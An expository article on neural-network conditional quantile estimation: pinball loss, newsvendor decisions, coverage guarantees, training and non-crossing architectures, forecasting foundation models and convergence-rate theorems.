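# Conditional quantile estimation with neural networks for decisions under uncertainty: what can and cannot be guaranteed

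## Quantiles, the pinball loss and the decisions that depend on them

Conditional quantile estimation means predicting a threshold that an uncertain outcome will not exceed with a chosen probability, given the facts available beforehand. A bakery that wants enough bread on nine days in ten needs such a threshold for demand, and it will be different for a wet Tuesday than for the Saturday before a holiday. Banks need thresholds for trading losses, and doctors may want a range that will contain a patient's blood pressure after treatment. Statisticians have estimated conditional quantiles with linear formulas since the 1970s, and researchers now also use neural networks, which are flexible functions with many adjustable parameters. A neural network fitted for this purpose is called a quantile network.

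Nobody observes a quantile directly, so guarantees about quantile forecasts need care. On a given day the bakery sees one figure for demand, which can neither confirm nor refute a forecast that demand would stay below 120 loaves with probability 0.9. A guarantee therefore has to concern averages over many days, and its meaning depends heavily on which days are included.

### The conditional quantile and the pinball loss

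Let Y stand for the outcome and X for the features, meaning everything on record before the outcome arrives. Write F(y | x) for the probability that Y is at most y when the features equal x. For a quantile level τ between 0 and 1, the conditional quantile is

q_τ(x) = the smallest y for which F(y | x) ≥ τ.

The word "smallest" matters only when F is flat or jumps. For a smooth distribution such as the normal, q_τ(x) is the point where F(y | x) equals τ. The level τ = 0.5 gives the conditional median, and τ = 0.9 allows a miss rate of α = 1 − τ = 0.1. The quantiles at levels 0.05 and 0.95 form an interval that contains the outcome with probability 0.9.

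A forecaster who wants the mean minimises squared error. A forecaster who wants a quantile minimises the pinball loss, an absolute error with different prices on its two sides:

ρ_τ(y, q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

With τ = 0.9, a forecast that is ten units too low costs 9 and a forecast that is ten units too high costs 1. Clearly the best forecast must then lie well above the median. That it lies exactly at the τ-quantile takes a short calculation. Leave the features aside for a moment and let F be the distribution function of Y, which for simplicity has no jumps. The expected loss of a forecast q is

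E[ρ_τ(Y, q)] = τ E[max(Y − q, 0)] + (1 − τ) E[max(q − Y, 0)].

Now raise q slightly. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome lies above q, and each unit of increase saves τ. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below, and each unit costs a further 1 − τ. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

−τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) is above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches the τ-quantile and rises afterwards. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces solutions of this kind back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888.

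The argument changes little when features are included, because the calculation applies separately at each value x. Among all functions of the features, q_τ(x) has the smallest expected pinball loss. Computing the loss requires only the recorded features and outcomes, so a quantile model can be fitted without knowing the true quantile.

Modern quantile regression began with *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978). Its linear model predicts a weighted sum of the features, x·β, and uses the weights β that minimise the total pinball loss over the data. Each level τ gets its own weights, so a feature can widen the distribution of outcomes as well as shift it. At τ = 0.5 the method minimises the sum of absolute errors, an approach that Edgeworth had already proposed and that had eighteenth-century forerunners.

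A fitted linear quantile has a counting property that Koenker recalls as the observation that started the work. Suppose the model includes a constant term and has p weights, and N of the n data points fall strictly below the fitted line. Then, barring coincidences in the data, τ lies between N/n and (N + p)/n. With 1,000 days of data, five weights and τ = 0.9, between 895 and 900 days must fall below the line. This is only weak evidence of a good model, because the count comes out right however badly a linear model describes the world, and it covers only the days used for fitting.

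### Decisions that are quantiles

Some decisions have a quantile as their exact answer. The standard example is the newsvendor problem. A vendor must choose a stock level q before demand D is known, and unsold papers are worthless by evening. Each unit of shortage costs b and each unit of surplus costs h, so the day's cost is

b max(D − q, 0) + h max(q − D, 0).

Let τ = b/(b + h). Then b = (b + h)τ and h = (b + h)(1 − τ), so the cost is the pinball loss at level τ multiplied by the constant b + h. The stock level with the lowest expected cost is therefore the b/(b + h) quantile of demand. If a missing unit costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the vendor should stock enough to meet demand on nine days in ten.

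The modern form of the problem goes back to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951), which uses a somewhat richer model. Suppose a unit costs k to buy and carry and sells for r, and each unit of unmet demand incurs a further penalty p. The best stock q then satisfies 1 − F(q) = k/(r + p). A surplus unit costs h = k and a missing one costs b = r + p − k, so the right-hand side equals h/(b + h), which gives the same ratio as before, F(q) = b/(b + h).

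The link between stock levels and quantiles depends on costs that grow in proportion to the error. The model of Arrow and colleagues also allows for a fixed penalty for running out, whatever the size of the shortage, and for a discount on large orders. Either one adds a term to the condition for the best stock, so the unit costs alone no longer determine the quantile level. If the fixed penalty is the only cost of a shortage, the best stock is the point where the density of demand is falling and equals the unit cost divided by the penalty. Arrow and colleagues also noted that earlier writers had fixed the probability of running out in advance, and that any such choice implicitly puts a value on the damage. By the formula above, a manager who insists on 90% availability acts as if each unit short cost nine times as much as each unit left over.

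With features, the vendor needs a rule that turns each day's information into a stock level. The best possible rule is the conditional quantile of demand at level b/(b + h) (Han, Hu and Shen, 2023). Their paper, *Deep Neural Newsvendor*, fits a neural network to past costs so that it outputs the stock level directly, without a separate demand forecast. The paper evaluates the network by its excess risk, also called regret, which is the expected cost under the fitted rule minus the expected cost under the best possible rule.

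Finance and insurance use quantiles to describe losses. For a loss L and a permitted miss rate α, the value-at-risk is the (1 − α) quantile,

VaR_α(L) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − α.

A rule that a loss must stay within some limit with probability at least 1 − α is the same as a rule that the VaR must not exceed the limit. A quantile, however, does not depend on how far beyond it the bad outcomes lie. For an estimate of typical demand that is an advantage, since a few freak days cannot distort it much. For a measure of danger it is a serious gap, and the conditional value-at-risk fills it with the average loss in the bad cases:

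CVaR_α(L) = E[L | L ≥ VaR_α(L)].

This form assumes a loss distribution without jumps, as do Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Suppose two portfolios each lose more than 100 with probability 0.1. In those cases, the first portfolio's losses are uniformly distributed between 100 and 120, and the second's between 100 and 1,000. Both have a VaR of 100 at α = 0.1, but their CVaRs are 110 and 550. Rockafellar and Uryasev also object that the VaR of two portfolios held together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, as if diversification created risk. CVaR does not have this defect, but it is harder to estimate because it averages all the quantiles above level 1 − α, and at α = 0.01 only about one observation in a hundred lies in that region.

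### Where a fitted model can go wrong

The results so far concern the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. Fitting a network minimises the average loss over a finite sample, and only among the functions its architecture can produce. Han and colleagues therefore split the excess risk into the approximation error, which is the excess risk of the best of these functions, and the stochastic error, which is the additional error from fitting on a finite sample. A larger network reduces the approximation error but tends to raise the stochastic error.

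A model class is misspecified when none of its members equals the true conditional quantile function. For linear models, Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004), in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, call the model correct when some weights β give q_τ(x) = x·β for essentially every x, and define the specification error at x as the gap between x·β and q_τ(x). More data reduces the stochastic error but cannot remove the specification error.

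Since the true quantile is out of sight, users mostly check a model by its coverage, the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile or, for an interval, inside it. Write q̂ for the fitted model. Marginal coverage at level τ means

P(Y ≤ q̂(X)) ≥ τ,

where the probability runs over everything at once: the data used for fitting, the features of the new case and its outcome. Even this modest property does not come free with the pinball loss. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, warn that intervals made from the fitted quantiles of neural networks "can substantially undercover". Marginal coverage is nevertheless attainable for any model through conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to widen or shift the predictions; the guarantee survives even an extremely poor fit, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations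 of Conformal Prediction*, explain, though the sets then become large.

Conditional coverage asks for the same probability at every single value of the features:

P(Y ≤ q̂(X) | X = x) ≥ τ for every x.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a medical example. A doctor gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure, and the ranges have 95% marginal coverage. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as the ranges for older patients are right often enough to keep the overall rate at 95%.

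Training-conditional coverage holds the fitted model fixed and averages only over new cases:

P(Y ≤ q̂(X) | the data used for fitting) ≥ τ.

A company fits its model once, on one data set, whereas marginal coverage averages over all the data sets it might have collected. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) describes a worst case in which one data set in ten leads to a model that misses every outcome and the other nine lead to models that miss none. Marginal coverage is then 90%, as promised, but one company in ten has a useless model. In practice, the aim is to guarantee that, for nearly all data sets, the fitted model's coverage falls short of τ by no more than a small margin. Such a guarantee still averages over the features, so it does not ensure coverage for the patients under 25.

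A guarantee for a quantile network can be a bound on estimation error (the distance between q̂ and q_τ), on coverage, or on the cost of the resulting decisions. None of these bounds automatically implies the others.

### Two shops and one stock level

Suppose a chain runs two shops that appear equally often in its records. Daily demand is normal with mean 100 in both, with a standard deviation of 10 in the steady shop and 30 in the volatile one. A missing unit costs b = 9 and a surplus unit h = 1, so the chain wants the 0.9 quantile of demand in each shop. For a normal distribution this lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 112.8 units for the steady shop and 138.4 for the volatile one. A perfect forecast of mean demand would be 100 for both shops, and stocking 100 units would leave each shop short on half of all days.

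Now suppose the model has to output the same number s for both shops. The pinball loss, averaged over the chain's days, is smallest at the 0.9 quantile of the pooled demand. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, s solves

½ Φ((s − 100)/10) + ½ Φ((s − 100)/30) = 0.9,

and the solution is about 125.8. That is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean in the steady shop and only 0.86 in the volatile one.

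| | Steady shop | Volatile shop | Both shops together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of demand | 10 | 30 | |
| Right stock level | 112.8 | 138.4 | |
| Coverage at the right level | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pooled stock level | 125.8 | 125.8 | 125.8 |
| Coverage at the pooled level | 99.5% | 80.5% | 90% |

A manager who checks the model over all days finds that its marginal coverage is 90%, as intended. But the volatile shop runs out on nearly one day in five, about twice the permitted rate, because it stocks 12.6 units too few. The steady shop stocks 13.0 units too many and runs out only about once in two hundred days. The chain therefore pays more than it would with the right level for each shop. More records would not help, because the estimate would still be 125.8 with unlimited data.

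Whether this model is misspecified depends on what the chain records. If the records name the shop but the model cannot use the name, then x includes the shop and the true q_0.9(x) takes two values. A model with a single output cannot equal it, so conditional coverage fails. If the records do not name the shop and contain nothing else that distinguishes the two, the true conditional quantile given the recorded features is 125.8. The model is then correct and fully satisfies the definition of conditional coverage, but the volatile shop still runs out on nearly one day in five. Economists face a version of this problem when a wage equation lacks any measure of ability or family background, the example Angrist and colleagues give when they work out the effect of omitted variables on linear quantile regression.

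## How quantile networks are built and trained

The chain with two shops could stock both correctly if its model gave a different number for each shop. A neural network can vary its output with any feature or combination of features, and nobody has to specify beforehand which ones matter. For a linear model, a standard algorithm finds the weights with the lowest total pinball loss, but no comparable algorithm exists for a network of useful size. Training instead approaches good weights through many small corrections, and the shape of the pinball loss affects how well those corrections work.

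### The output layer and the gradient

The simplest networks pass the features through a series of layers. Each layer except the last computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each, and applies a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer computes one weighted sum per output and applies no nonlinear function, since a quantile may be any number. The network has one output for a single quantile level and usually K outputs for K levels, which share all the earlier layers.

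Training starts from random weights. For a small batch of past cases, the software computes the forecasts, their pinball loss and the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight is the slope of the loss in the forecast times the slope of the forecast in that weight. The choice of loss affects only the slope in the forecast, which for the pinball loss is

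∂ρ_τ(y, q̂)/∂q̂ = −τ if y > q̂, and 1 − τ if y < q̂.

The pinball loss has slope τ in the residual y − q̂ when the outcome is above the forecast and τ − 1 when it is below. With τ = 0.9 and a forecast of 110 loaves, the training correction pushes the forecast up with strength 0.9 whether demand is 111 or 400. Any demand below 110 pushes it down with strength 0.1. Over many cases with the same features, the pushes cancel at the 0.9 quantile.

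Under squared error, the gradient grows with the error, so the day with 400 loaves would dominate its batch. The pinball loss avoids this, but Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toto 2.0*, a report on a family of forecasting models, that its gradient shows which way to move the forecast but not how far off it is. The optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into steps, has to set the step length from its record of earlier gradients.

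A large network can keep reducing its training loss long after its forecasts for new data have stopped improving. In the extreme case, it reproduces every training outcome exactly, so the pinball loss is zero at every level and the interval between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles has no width. The usual protection is early stopping, in which the researcher sets aside some cases for validation, computes the loss on them after each pass through the training data, and stops training when that loss no longer falls. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, use a validation set a quarter the size of the training set and allow at most 1,000 passes.

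Most users want several quantiles, and training then minimises the average loss over the levels,

L = (1/K) · [ρ_τ₁(y, q̂₁) + … + ρ_τ_K(y, q̂_K)].

The levels do not contribute equally to this average. If the outcome is standard normal, the expected loss at the true quantile is 0.399 for the median but only 0.103 for level 0.95, so the median contributes about four times as much. In *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, Brettin and Zanna (2026) therefore weight each level by the inverse of its expected loss, which they calculate for a normal distribution because the true one is unknown. In their experiments with 19 levels, the weights alone made little difference.

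### Why extreme levels are hard

At level 0.999, the pinball loss penalises a forecast that is too low 999 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This heavy penalty does not make training quick, because it only offsets the rarity of outcomes above the forecast. At the true 0.999 quantile, one outcome in a thousand lies above the forecast, and these outcomes supply half of the total gradient magnitude. In a data set of 10,000 cases, that half comes from about ten cases, and a different ten would have given a different forecast.

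Adding training data can improve a network's estimates at some quantile levels and not others. *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) added 83 synthetic days of extreme rain to the training set of a network with a separate output for each level. On a score for detecting rainfall of 200 mm, where 1 is perfect, the median output improved from 0.405 to 0.866. The 0.999 output did not benefit, apparently because its loss already gave the real extremes so much weight that the synthetic days added only about 10% to the total. Adding synthetic extremes also changes the distribution whose quantiles the network estimates, although the study puts the resulting shift in the median below 0.6%.

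Density is the other part of the difficulty. The expected gradient is F(q) − τ, as the derivation of the pinball loss showed, and its own slope in q is the density of outcomes at q. Where outcomes are sparse, a forecast can be well off target and still receive almost no net push. For a plain sample quantile without features, the variance of the estimate from n cases is roughly

τ(1 − τ) / (n · f(q_τ)²),

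where f is the density. For normal outcomes this is 2.8 times as large at τ = 0.95 as at the median, and 8.9 times as large at τ = 0.99. For a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with two degrees of freedom, the factor at 0.95 is already about 28, which means a typical error 5.3 times as large. Shen and colleagues' simulations come close to this figure. With 512 training cases and noise from that same distribution, Shen and colleagues found that an ordinary quantile network was off by 0.346 on average at level 0.95 and by 0.078 at the median, a ratio of 4.4.

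At still higher levels, there may be no observations beyond the quantile. Statisticians then usually use extreme value theory, which fits a formula to the largest observations and extrapolates from it. According to *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025), most such methods are linear or use classical smoothing, and extending deep quantile regression to these levels remains a task for future research.

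### Smoothing the kink

The pinball loss also has a kink where the forecast equals the outcome, and its slope jumps there between τ − 1 and τ. On either side of the kink the slope is constant, so a miss of 0.001 units produces as large a gradient as a miss of 10 units in the same direction. Training with a fixed learning rate therefore keeps overshooting the minimum. Luo, Wu and Wu (2026) also argue in *ConquerNet* that kinks and sharp minima tend to produce networks that do worse on new data.

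Their remedy averages the loss over a small window around each residual u = y − q̂. Write ρ_τ(v) for the pinball loss of a residual v. The smoothed loss is

ℓ_h(u) = ∫ ρ_τ(v) K_h(v − u) dv,

where K_h is a weighting function, called a kernel, that integrates to one and whose width grows with the bandwidth h. With a flat kernel, which gives equal weight to everything within a distance h, the slope for |u| ≤ h becomes τ − ½ + u/(2h). It rises steadily from τ − 1 at u = −h to τ at u = h, and outside the window nothing changes. The smoothed loss is still convex, so it has not acquired any false minima as a function of the forecast.

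Smoothing shifts the target a little. Averaging over the window has the same effect on the expected loss as adding random noise of scale h to every outcome, so the minimum lies at the quantile of the noisier outcome. In the steady shop, where the right stock level was 112.8, a normal kernel with h = 1 moves the minimum to 112.9, which hardly matters, but h = 5 moves it to 114.3. If h is very small, the smoothed loss has nearly the same kink as the original. Luo and colleagues shrink the bandwidth h as the data grow, in one set-up from 0.01 with 1,000 cases to 0.001 with 10,000. They also offer a rule that picks h by the loss on held-out data.

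They compared three smoothing kernels with an unsmoothed network of the same size, in three simulated settings and at five quantile levels, repeating each run 50 times. With 10,000 training cases, the smoothed networks were more accurate in most comparisons, particularly at levels 0.05 and 0.95. In a typical case, with five features and five hidden layers, smoothing reduced the mean squared error at level 0.95 from 0.167 to between 0.139 and 0.154. The largest reduction, from 0.388 to about 0.07, came from a ten-layer network in a setting with two features. But the unsmoothed network's error in that setting was only 0.128 with 5,000 cases. It probably tripled with twice the data because a few training runs failed, so smoothing may have helped here mostly by preventing such failures.

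With only 1,000 cases in the same two-feature setting, the unsmoothed ten-layer network beat all three smoothed versions at all five quantile levels. Luo and colleagues consider 1,000 cases too few for networks of this size, smoothed or not. On body-mass-index records of about 35,000 women, where the true quantiles are unknown, smoothing changed the pinball loss by less than 1% at every level. Training with smoothing took about 80% of the usual time. Smoothing does not make up for missing data in the tails, and Luo and colleagues say it cannot fully solve the problem of a vanishing density.

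### Quantile crossing and its remedies

The averaged loss does not force the outputs for different levels into the right order. A network may forecast 118 loaves at level 0.9 and 115 at level 0.95, which would give demand between 115 and 118 a probability of −0.05. True quantiles never cross, so every crossing is an estimation error. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) shows how crossing can arise even in linear models. When separate models for each level predicted students' test scores from their earlier scores, the quantiles crossed among the students with the highest earlier scores, where the maximum mark narrows the range of outcomes.

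The simplest remedy is to sort the network's outputs, which never increases the total loss. The pinball loss is τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0). Suppose the outputs for levels τ₁ < τ₂ are a and b, with a > b. Swapping them leaves the sum of the two maximum terms unchanged and lowers the sum of the other terms by (τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b). For the two bread forecasts, the reduction is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, whatever demand turns out to be.

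*A PyTorch Framework* argues that frequent crossing means the underlying model has not captured the shape of the data, and that sorting the outputs does not change the model. The paper recommends constraints during fitting when crossings are common or when the raw outputs must make sense without sorting. However, it demonstrates its method on linear models and only sketches the extension to neural networks.

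A penalty acts during training. Brettin and Zanna add to the loss the term

η · [max(q̂₁ − q̂₂, 0) + … + max(q̂_{K−1} − q̂_K, 0)],

where η sets its strength. It is zero when the outputs are in order and grows with the size of each violation. Crossings become rarer, but they can still occur.

Networks with positive increments prevent predicted quantiles from crossing by design. One output gives the lowest quantile. Each of the others is made positive by a transformation such as log(1 + eᵗ) and gives the step up to the next level. Each forecast is the lowest quantile plus all the steps up to its level. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) uses this construction to predict the logarithm of survival times. A drawback is that the lowest quantile is part of every sum, so it receives gradients from all K levels, and training adjusts it to suit the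 whole range as well as its own level.

In the non-crossing network of Shen and colleagues, one output, v, is the mean of all K quantiles, and the other outputs are converted into positive gaps between neighbouring quantiles. With three quantiles, v = 100, and gaps of 6 and 9, the lowest quantile must be 93, because 93, 99 and 108 have a mean of 100. The network computes the gaps with a function whose output is always positive, because ReLU could produce gaps of zero and so merge neighbouring quantiles.

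Shen and colleagues tested the designs on simulated data with one feature, using 512 training cases, 19 quantile levels and 100 repetitions. In the linear setting, the noise is heavy-tailed and the quantiles are parallel straight lines. In the wave setting, both the centre and the spread change with the feature. The table gives the average absolute distance between the estimated and true quantiles.

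| Network | Linear, τ = 0.05 | Linear, τ = 0.5 | Linear, τ = 0.95 | Wave, τ = 0.05 | Wave, τ = 0.5 | Wave, τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained outputs | 0.363 | 0.078 | 0.346 | 0.284 | 0.228 | 0.301 |
| Lowest quantile plus increments | 0.604 | 0.085 | 0.298 | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.256 |
| Mean plus gaps | 0.296 | 0.085 | 0.296 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.228 |

The increment network is least accurate at the lowest level, where all its sums start, and fairly accurate at the top. The mean-and-gaps network matches or beats the unconstrained one almost everywhere. So keeping the quantiles in the right order need not reduce accuracy, though Shen and colleagues were testing their own design and all the networks were small.

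### The climate study's comparison

Brettin and Zanna ran a larger comparison, again on data with known quantiles. They drew 10,000 training cases from each of three distributions. In the first, the outcome was the square of the feature plus skewed noise. In the second, the outcome lay between 0 and 1, and the shape of its distribution varied with the feature. The third came from a simulated particle moving at random among three basins, so for some values of the feature the outcome clustered around two separate values. They trained 100 copies of each type of network on each distribution, starting from different random weights, because the starting weights alone can change the result noticeably.

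The penalised network was usually the most accurate, by a small margin. On the second data set, the share of test cases with a crossing fell from more than 25% without the penalty to less than 3% with it. On the third, roughly 20% of the networks without a penalty produced crossings, compared with two of the 100 penalised networks. The increment networks never produced crossings, but they tended to have larger errors than the networks that output the quantiles directly.

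Brettin and Zanna suspect that the long sums make the higher quantiles unstable. The table above suggests that the cause is instead the use of the lowest quantile as the anchor, but neither study isolates the cause. The climate study did not include the mean-and-gaps design, so its result is evidence against only one way of building increments. It also used the same settings for all networks on a given data set, and its authors acknowledge that further tuning might change the results. On present evidence, a user who needs a strict guarantee of order can get one with little computation by sorting the quantiles, and can add a penalty to reduce the amount of sorting needed.

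### Networks that take the level as an input

A network with K outputs estimates quantiles only at the K levels its designer chose. If τ is instead an input alongside the features, one network can represent the whole function q̂(x, τ). This design, the implicit quantile network, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from the rewards it receives. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* to predict the distribution of the return for each possible move in a video game. The return is the total of future rewards, with later ones discounted.

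The network converts the quantile level τ into 64 numbers, cos(πiτ) for i = 0 to 63, and a small layer turns these into a list with one entry for each feature the network has extracted from the screen. The network multiplies this list by the features entry by entry and passes the result through the remaining layers. At each training update, the program draws new values of τ uniformly between 0 and 1 and applies the pinball loss at those levels, with a quadratic section near zero to smooth the kink. Over many updates, this approximates the loss averaged over all levels.

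On a standard set of 57 Atari games, the median score was 218% of a human player's, compared with 193% for an earlier program with a fixed list of quantiles. Another program, Rainbow, which combined several unrelated improvements, reached 230%. Game scores are only indirect evidence about quantiles. The full return is unknown when the program makes an update, so it trains on the latest reward plus the network's own estimate for the next position. A program can also play well with badly calibrated quantiles if it ranks the moves correctly.

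Since the network takes τ as an input, the user can change how much risk the agent takes by changing which quantile levels to average. Averaging over τ between 0 and 0.1 gives the mean return in the worst tenth of cases, which is the CVaR with the sign reversed because low returns are bad. Dabney and colleagues found that acting on this average improved scores markedly in two of six games and lowered them somewhat in two others. They could not fully explain the gains, but suggested that caution may keep a player alive longer.

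Random levels can also be used to simulate outcomes, because with x fixed, the network's outputs at uniform draws of τ are draws from the predicted distribution. Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025) build a general prediction method on this idea in *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction*. They caution that the method still makes assumptions, because the choice of architecture and loss implicitly limits the distributions the network can represent.

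An implicit network's quantile estimates can still cross at any two levels unless its design makes the output increase in τ. Such monotone networks exist, but *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) found very little work that applies them to forecasting. An implicit network also accepts any τ, but training gives it little information about very high levels. When τ is drawn uniformly during training, only about one draw in a thousand exceeds 0.999, so the output at that level is mostly an extrapolation from lower ones.

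### Quantile outputs in large forecasting models

Quantile outputs are now common in time series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many series from many fields and then applied to new series without further fitting. Toto 2.0, which the software-monitoring company Datadog released in June 2026 in five sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, illustrates why developers have moved to quantiles. Its predecessor described each future value by a mixture of Student-t distributions, a weighted combination of heavy-tailed bell curves, and was trained to maximise the probability of the observed data under that mixture. When Khwaja and colleagues scaled the model up, the mixture became numerically unstable for large values inside the network, and a variance term in its formula made it diverge when predictions came close to zero.

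Toto 2.0 instead outputs nine quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9, trains them with the averaged pinball loss and sorts them when it forecasts. The loss contains no variance term, and its gradient with respect to any output is at most 0.9 in size for a single observation, however extreme. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that the uniform size of the gradients left Adam, the most common optimiser, with too little information to set its step sizes. They replaced it for most of the network with NorMuon, which balances the size of the updates across the network's units.

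Quantiles also suit the rescaling that such models need. Time series from computer systems range from a few requests a second to millions, and Toto 2.0 compresses them with a function that is nearly linear for small values and logarithmic for large ones. Applying an increasing function to an outcome transforms its quantiles by the same function, so the model can train on the compressed scale and convert its forecasts back exactly. This would not work for a mean, because the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average.

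Other recent models use the same approach. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, hide stretches of each series during training and compute the pinball loss only on the hidden values. Their deliberately ordinary network was statistically tied with three leading models on a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. In their experiments the mix of training data had a large effect on accuracy, so a high rank on such a benchmark is weak evidence for the merits of an output layer. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (November 2026) also uses nine quantile levels and the averaged loss, and leaves unobserved values out of it. Leaving values out is enough for gaps in a record, but sales figures cut short by a stockout need a different loss.

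Whether quantile outputs beat a standard distribution depends on the outcome being predicted. Brettin and Zanna compared their quantile network with one that outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, using a score equal to twice the average pinball loss across quantile levels. For daily maximum temperatures, the quantile network scored better at 836 of 1,501 weather stations, but the difference between the two networks was statistically significant at only 19. The quantile network was clearly better for rainfall, which is never negative and is strongly skewed. For rainfall, the normal network scored worse than even a network that predicted a single value with no spread.

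A fixed list of levels may not include the one a decision needs. A retailer for whom a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a surplus one needs the 0.95 quantile of demand, which a model with outputs at 0.1 to 0.9 does not provide. *Aurora-X* (2026), a forecasting model designed for extreme values, takes the level τ as an input and so returns a number for any level. Its training draws levels uniformly but does not force the predicted quantiles to increase with the level, so its estimate of the 0.95 quantile may exceed its estimate of the 0.99 quantile.

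## Theorems on how close a trained network comes to the true quantile

The distance between a trained network's forecasts and the true quantiles cannot be observed on real data, but statisticians can prove an upper limit on it, or on the loss it causes, for a given number of training cases. Proofs that networks with one hidden layer approach the true quantile go back to 1992. *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks* (Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen, 2020) extended the theory to deep networks and showed that, for broad classes of problems, hardly any method could guarantee a smaller error.

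Most of these bounds have the form

constant × (a power of log n) × n^(−r),

where n is the number of training cases. The exponent r, called the rate, determines how much data an improvement costs. If r is 1/2, halving the bound takes four times the data, and if r is 1/7, it takes 2⁷ = 128 times.

### Approximation error against stochastic error

Han and colleagues split the excess risk with a little algebra. Write R(f) for the expected cost of a stocking rule f and Rₙ(f) for its average cost on the training cases. Let f̂ be the network with the lowest Rₙ among all those the architecture can produce, and f° the one with the lowest R. Then

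R(f̂) − R(f°) = [R(f̂) − Rₙ(f̂)] + [Rₙ(f̂) − Rₙ(f°)] + [Rₙ(f°) − R(f°)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since f̂ has the lowest training loss. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over all networks in the class. The stochastic error is therefore at most twice this gap, and the excess risk is at most twice this gap plus the approximation error R(f°) − R(q_τ).

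The largest gap grows with the size of the network, because a larger class contains more functions that fit chance patterns in the training data. Suppose demand has a fixed maximum, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the network's output stays within fixed limits. Then, with high probability, the gap is at most a constant times √(S·L·log S·log n / n), where S is the number of weights and L is the number of hidden layers.

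The approximation error shrinks as the network grows, at a speed that depends on the smoothness β of the true quantile function. β is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. With β = 1, the function cannot change faster than some fixed rate, and with β = 2 the same holds for its slopes. A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function, so it needs fewer pieces to follow a smooth target than a jagged one. It also needs more pieces when there are more features, because the pieces have to cover a space with p dimensions, where p is the number of features.

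Let m be a measure of size that grows like the network's width times its depth. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the stochastic error is then m/√n and the bound on the approximation error is m^(−2β/p). They are equal when m = n^(p/(2p + 4β)), and the excess risk is then of order

n^(−β/(2β + p)).

The rate depends only on the product of width and depth, so a wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one with the same product converge equally fast, though the deep one has fewer weights.

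This balance is unnecessary if the network can represent the true quantile function exactly. A linear function needs only two hidden units, because z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0). The approximation error is then zero, the excess risk of a fixed network falls roughly as 1/√n, and extra layers only add stochastic error.

### A sharper rate and what no method can beat

With β = 2 and p = 10, the exponent β/(2β + p) is 1/7, so halving the high-probability bound takes 128 times as much data. Han and colleagues also prove a better rate, n^(−2β/(2β + p)), for the expected excess risk, which averages over the data sets the vendor might have collected. For this rate the exponent is 2/7, so halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data.

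The improvement depends on an upper limit for the density of demand near the target quantile. The expected cost has zero slope at its minimum, so under this limit a forecast that misses the quantile by a small Δ raises the cost by an amount of order Δ², rather than the order Δ that the cruder argument allows. The approximation error falls to order m^(−4β/p). The stochastic error also improves, to about m²/n, although this takes a different proof. Intuitively, two similar rules have nearly the same cost on any given day, so comparing them involves little noise.

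A vendor who fits one model may care less about the average error over hypothetical data sets than about a bound that holds with high probability. Han and colleagues suspected that a better proof might improve their high-probability bound too, and *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* proves a sharper one for the distance between the fitted and the true quantile function. The squared distance, averaged over cases, reaches the sharper rate, and the probability of a much larger error falls exponentially. The proof needs conditions on the density that Han and colleagues' high-probability bound does not. The factor of 128 therefore partly reflects weaker assumptions, and the factor of 11 is the better guide where the density is well behaved.

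Han and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For any method that learns a stocking rule from n cases, there is a demand function with smoothness β for which the method's expected excess risk is at least a constant times n^(−2β/(2β + p)). The quantile network is therefore minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that, apart from those factors, its worst-case error over this class of problems is of the same order as the smallest that any method can achieve.

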